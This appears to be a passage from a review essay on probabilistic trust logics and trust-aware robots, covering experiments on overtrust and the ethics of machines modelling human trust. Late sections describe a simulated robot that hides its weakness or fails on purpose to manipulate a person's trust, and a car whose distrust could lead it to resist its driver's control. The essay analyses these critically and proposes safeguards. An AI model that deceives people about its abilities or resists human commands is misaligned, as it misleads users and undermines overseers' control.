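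Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, extended degrees of trust to groups and chains. In their logic, GTL, the degree of trust is the share of relevant states in which the claim is true. If the claim is true in three out of four, the degree is 75%. They also corrected a flaw in BT, which let a group with no relevant states trust an agent about anything, even a contradiction. They proved that checking GTL is PSPACE-complete for systems described as a set of interacting programs, but reported no experiments.

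Counting states is simple but ignores how likely each one is. Suppose a robot can end up in four relevant states and drops the tablets in one of them. GTL gives a trust of 75% whether the robot drops them once in two attempts or once in a thousand, whereas PRTL\* would account for the difference. GTL also leaves out whether the trusted agent is able to do the task, which Bentahar and colleagues leave for future work. It therefore has no counterpart to competence trust, the kind that was misplaced in the Williston crash.

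Bentahar and colleagues criticise logics that derive trust from beliefs, desires and intentions, because these logics require the trusting agent to have such private mental states. The objection is reasonable for trading software, whose designers may not need those states. It is weaker for a passenger in a driverless car, whose expectations about the car affect whether they keep watching the road.

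## What can the work offer to ethics and human oversight?

A logic that calculates a passenger's trust is useful to an overseer only if real passengers form trust, and act on it, roughly as the logic assumes. The PRTL\* papers contain no experiments with people. The closest evidence from Oxford is in *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, a doctoral thesis that entered the university's archive in June 2022. Maciej Olejnik, the co-author of the 2019 article, probably wrote it.

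### Evidence from people

The thesis describes a related framework, "cognitive stochastic multiplayer games", and implements it in the programming language WebPPL. The agents pursue both physical rewards, such as money, and mental ones, such as keeping somebody's trust or avoiding guilt. They usually choose the action with the highest expected value, and a single setting controls how often they do. According to npm's *webppl cognitive agents*, the documentation of a software library that matches the thesis, a setting of 0 makes choices completely random and anything above 100 makes them almost perfectly rational.

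Each agent knows its own mental state and has to estimate everyone else's. The modeller writes a rule that updates each estimate using the previous estimate, the action the agent has just seen, the situation and the agent's beliefs about the other's goals. In the investment game, for example, the rule might raise Bob's estimate of Alice's trust whenever she invests. PRTL\* instead derives trust from all the histories an agent cannot rule out. The WebPPL rules are easier to compute and probably closer to the shortcuts people take, but the quality of the resulting trust value depends on the quality of the rule.

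The thesis first applies the tool to synthetic case studies, where cognitive reasoning explains behaviour from earlier experiments that standard equilibrium analysis often misses. It then reports a test in which people played the Trust Game, which resembles Alice and Bob's game, against a custom bot, with the roles of investor and recipient assigned at random. The tool predicted people's behaviour as well as the best existing methods, and better in some circumstances.

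This evidence supports the general approach of combining prior beliefs with observed behaviour. It is weaker support for any particular trust value, because a generous player may invest as much as a trusting one.

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, by Xie, Bodala and colleagues, reports a 2019 experiment that bears more directly on the distinction between competence and disposition trust. The 400 online participants decided whether to let a simulated drone choose its own destination or spend points to steer it themselves. The drones differed in ability and in how readily they took risks. For instance, a capable drone succeeded in 66% of thunderstorms and an incapable one in none. Participants saw the results of five search missions, then made the same kind of decision about mapping and firefighting without seeing any results.

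People judged the drone's capability and its intention separately, and both judgements contributed to the trust they reported. Reported trust alone predicted poorly whether they would hand over control, but a statistical model that also included capability and intention did much better. Cautious people delegated less to a drone they thought intended to take risks, while risk-seeking people delegated more.

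These results support having two trust operators, but they also suggest some changes in how to use them:

- The task in the formula should include the user's preferences. "The drone finds the targets" is too coarse for someone who also cares how much risk it takes.
- Participants acted on the intentions they *inferred*, which favours the alternative definition of disposition trust for predicting reliance.
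- Some of the trust that people reported had nothing to do with capability or intention, yet it still affected their decisions. PRTL\* has no operator for it.

The experiment also produced a case of overtrust. The incapable but cautious drone usually chose safe locations, so it succeeded more often than its ability alone would suggest. Xie and colleagues had told half the participants that another person was steering. In that group, 62.5% of those with this drone thought it was capable, and only 25% identified it correctly. Bayes' rule would give easy successes less weight, so the result suggests that people don't always update their beliefs as PRTL\* assumes.

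### Robots that plan around trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a robot a model of its partner's trust to use in planning. The robot and a person had to clear three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The person could let the robot take each object or step in. Clearing the glass earned the team 3 points and breaking it lost them 9, whereas clearing a bottle earned 1 point and dropping it lost none. The robot could not observe trust directly, so it estimated the person's trust on a seven-level scale, using a model learned from 222 earlier participants.

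The best plan was to start with the bottles to build trust and leave the glass until last. A comparison robot that did not account for trust started with the glass. In an online experiment with 201 participants, the trust-aware robot reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With a real robot and 20 participants, the reductions were 100% and 71%.

The seven levels summarize the person's entire history with the robot. PRTL\* keeps that history in full, which makes the general checking problem undecidable, so the experiments give some support to the Oxford group's idea of a simpler memory. But given what Xie and colleagues found, a single level is probably too simple for a robot with several jobs, and Chen and colleagues list this simplification among their limitations. A later system, in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), tracked beliefs about both intention and capability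 and improved team performance and trust.

Fewer interventions are a good sign for human oversight only if the robot is reliable without them. Chen and colleagues' robot met this condition, because it succeeded every time in both experiments. If it had often broken the glass, the same reduction would have meant that people were failing to stop it.

More recent work has brought this kind of planning closer to formal verification. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines a model of trust as a hidden variable with goals written in a temporal logic. It applies to a robot whose human supervisor may intervene when trust is low.

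The wider field is still young. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) found 101 studies from 2013 to 2023 that validated a mathematical trust model in an experiment. The PRTL\* papers would not have met these criteria because they report no experiment. The review distinguishes "artificial trust", a robot's trust in others, from "natural trust", its estimate of how far others trust it. PRTL\* can express both, because either party can be the truster. Vinanzi and colleagues also argue that models meant to predict or influence people need to include reciprocity and the repair of broken trust, as well as a robot's performance.

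Kwiatkowska's group has since studied psychological games, in which a player's payoff depends on what the players expected as well as what happened. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) added prototype support for these games to PRISM-games and applied it to human behaviour in traffic. The games can represent motives such as trust, fear and regret. But in equilibrium every player's beliefs must match what the others actually do, so overtrust, which is a mistaken belief, cannot occur. PRTL\* therefore remains more suitable for an overseer who wants to know whether somebody trusts a machine too much.

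### The test for overtrust

In 2017, Huang and colleagues proposed a test that compares Alice's trust with an outside rating. Suppose an agency studies Bob's investment record and gives him a trust value of q. A model checker then evaluates this formula:

DT>q(Alice, Bob) *investor*

Alice overtrusts Bob if her disposition trust in his being an investor is greater than the rating q. Before Bob has done anything, her trust is 1/2, so she overtrusts him if the rating is 0.4 but not if it is 0.6.

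An overseer is more likely to ask about a task, such as sharing the money, and the main definition of disposition trust causes a problem for such questions. Suppose Bob's threshold is 0.9, so that even as an investor he keeps Alice's money. His real chance of sharing is 0, and Alice's disposition trust is also 0, although she still expects him to share with probability 3/8. The test therefore finds no overtrust, even though the machine is worse than its user thinks. Under the alternative definition, her trust is 3/8 and the test detects the overtrust. This problem is an inference from the definitions, and using the alternative would be a simple remedy.

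To apply the test to a real person and a real machine, an overseer would need three things.

A valid model of the person has to describe what the person notices, remembers and concludes, which is difficult even for a simple task. When Chen and colleagues added trust to their model of when people intervene, the model fitted the data only slightly better, partly because people varied so much. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, found that some experimental results conflicted with their framework.

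Alice's prior of 1/2 is an assumption. If she had started at 1/3, a rating of 0.4 would no longer show overtrust. Questionnaires can measure people's priors, but the answers may not match behaviour. Xie and colleagues' participants reported more trust in a supposed human partner than in a robot, yet did not delegate to the human significantly more often. The WebPPL tool can instead infer people's characteristics from their past choices, but those choices should involve machines. *Algorithm exploitation*, by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, reports nine experiments in which people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but were less inclined to cooperate in return.

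**An independent measure of reliability.** The rating must be a probability for the same task under the same conditions. A drone's record on easy missions is weak evidence of how it will perform in storms, just as good braking behind other cars did not show that the Tesla at Williston would brake for a crossing truck. A software update can also make an old record irrelevant.

Obtaining all of this for each driver during a journey would be hard. The test is more realistic at the design stage, when a manufacturer could run it over a wide range of plausible priors and look for the kinds of user who end up overtrusting the car. If the question has a deadline, such as the first ten trips, it can fall within the version of the logic that a computer can check.

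### The ethical case

The group wants the logic to do more than detect overtrust. Lahijanian argues that people instinctively expect robots to behave morally. A firefighting robot may have to choose which of two people to save. A care robot's owner may give it instructions that conflict with other people's interests, as in the film *Robot & Frank*, where a robot joins its owner in a robbery for the sake of his wellbeing. Lahijanian holds that these moral expectations give rise to the notion of trust between people and robots. Researchers need to understand, formalise and express trust to design machines that make trustworthy decisions and are therefore ethically reliable.

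In a conference talk reported by Science in Poland, Kwiatkowska asked whether a car that cannot brake in time should hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a tree and sacrifice its passenger, and which kind of car people would rather drive. She also asked when a car should not trust the person inside it, since some drivers give foolish commands to test it. She expected further progress to require social scientists and policymakers as well as engineers.

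PRTL\* cannot settle the dilemmas. It can express how far a victim trusts the firefighting robot to save her, but not whether the robot ought to save her or the other person. Somebody has to make that decision first and write it into the robot's goals or rules. The logic might then show who can rely on the result, but it faces the following difficulties in doing so. All of them are inferences from the framework and the experiments, although parts of each appear in the literature.

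### Trust is not trustworthiness

Lahijanian moves quickly from trust to trustworthy decisions, but trustworthiness is a property of the machine, whereas trust is in the mind of the person relying on it. Xie and colleagues make a similar distinction between a robot's true capability and people's estimate of it. A perfect formal account of trust could therefore still leave the machine unreliable. Trust is also relative to a task, which need not be a good one, so Frank could completely trust his robot's willingness to help with a robbery.

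The best reply is that PRTL\* can describe both the machine, with the operator P, and the user's beliefs about it, with the operator B. A designer could therefore require the following at every point in a journey:

B≥0.9(User) *brakes* → P≥0.9 *brakes*

The logic can express the requirement that if a user believes to degree 0.9 or more that the car will brake, the probability that it will brake is at least 0.9. A logic without beliefs can express a requirement for good brakes, but not this link between the brakes and the user's confidence in them. A designer can satisfy the requirement by improving the car or by correcting the user's beliefs. The logic can also include people other than the robot's owner, such as the victims of Frank's robbery, whose trust that the robot will leave their property alone should count too.

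This reply supports the claim that formalised trust is a useful addition to ethical design, but not the stronger claim that ethical reliability requires it. A robot that never takes part in robberies is more reliable in that respect whether or not anyone has calculated Frank's trust in it.

### A machine could raise trust without deserving it

A machine that can calculate how much someone trusts it can also look for ways to maintain or increase that trust. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it can support long-term cooperation. The WebPPL library also allows agents to value being trusted. In an example from its documentation, Alice values Bob's trust, among other things.

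Chen and colleagues' simulations show how maximising trust can go wrong. They assumed that the robot would drop the wine glass nine times out of ten, and computed the plan that would maximise human trust. The robot went for the glass first, because trust is lowest at the beginning and the person is then most likely to step in and never see the robot fail. Nobody programmed the robot to hide its weakness, but the goal of maximising trust produced a plan that did so.

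One reply is to reward the machine for the team's results instead. When Chen and colleagues did this, the robot first tried to pick up the can, to find out how far the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it dropped the bottles to reduce the person's trust, so that they would be more likely to take over when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for the plan that maximised trust.

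The change of goal corrects the overtrust, but by a kind of deception, since it leads the person to think that the robot cannot hold a bottle. Chen and colleagues chose deliberate failure partly because their robot arm could not speak. A robot that can communicate should warn the person about the glass. Designers could also make accurate trust a requirement, as in the formula about braking, and forbid the machine to influence trust except by giving true information or doing its job. An outside body would still have to check the result, because a company that profits from heavy use of its product has a reason to prefer high trust to accurate trust.

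### A machine that distrusts people may resist their control

Kwiatkowska's question about foolish commands raises a problem, because a car that can judge its driver incompetent may ignore a driver who is right. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a child whom the cameras have missed. The car detects no reason for the swerve, so its trust in the driver falls just when it should obey. Its judgement depends on priors and observations that can be as mistaken as a person's. Human control matters most when the car is wrong, but a car that has misread the road may well misjudge the driver too.

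Some distrust is justified, however. A robot that always obeyed would help Frank with his robbery, and Karpus and colleagues' results suggest that people will take advantage of cooperative machines. A robot can also distrust a person without disobeying them. In an example from Vinanzi and colleagues, a robot helping somebody set a table learns that this person often drops dishes, so it offers to carry the dishes and suggests that the person fetch the cutlery. The person can still refuse. A car could similarly warn the driver, slow down or ask the driver to confirm a strange command.

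The Oxford framework also offers a way to protect human control. An agent can use its beliefs and trust only to choose among the intentions that the modeller permits. A car's designer could permit only the intention to stop as soon as it is safe once a command to stop has been given. The car would then have to stop even if it had no trust in its driver. Trust could still influence less critical decisions, such as whether to accept a request to drive faster.

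This protection depends on the real car following its model and recognising the command. The designer must also decide who has the authority to give the command, since a driver, a child in the back seat and a police officer at the roadside may want different things. A passenger can be entitled to stop the car no matter how low the car's estimate of their driving ability is.
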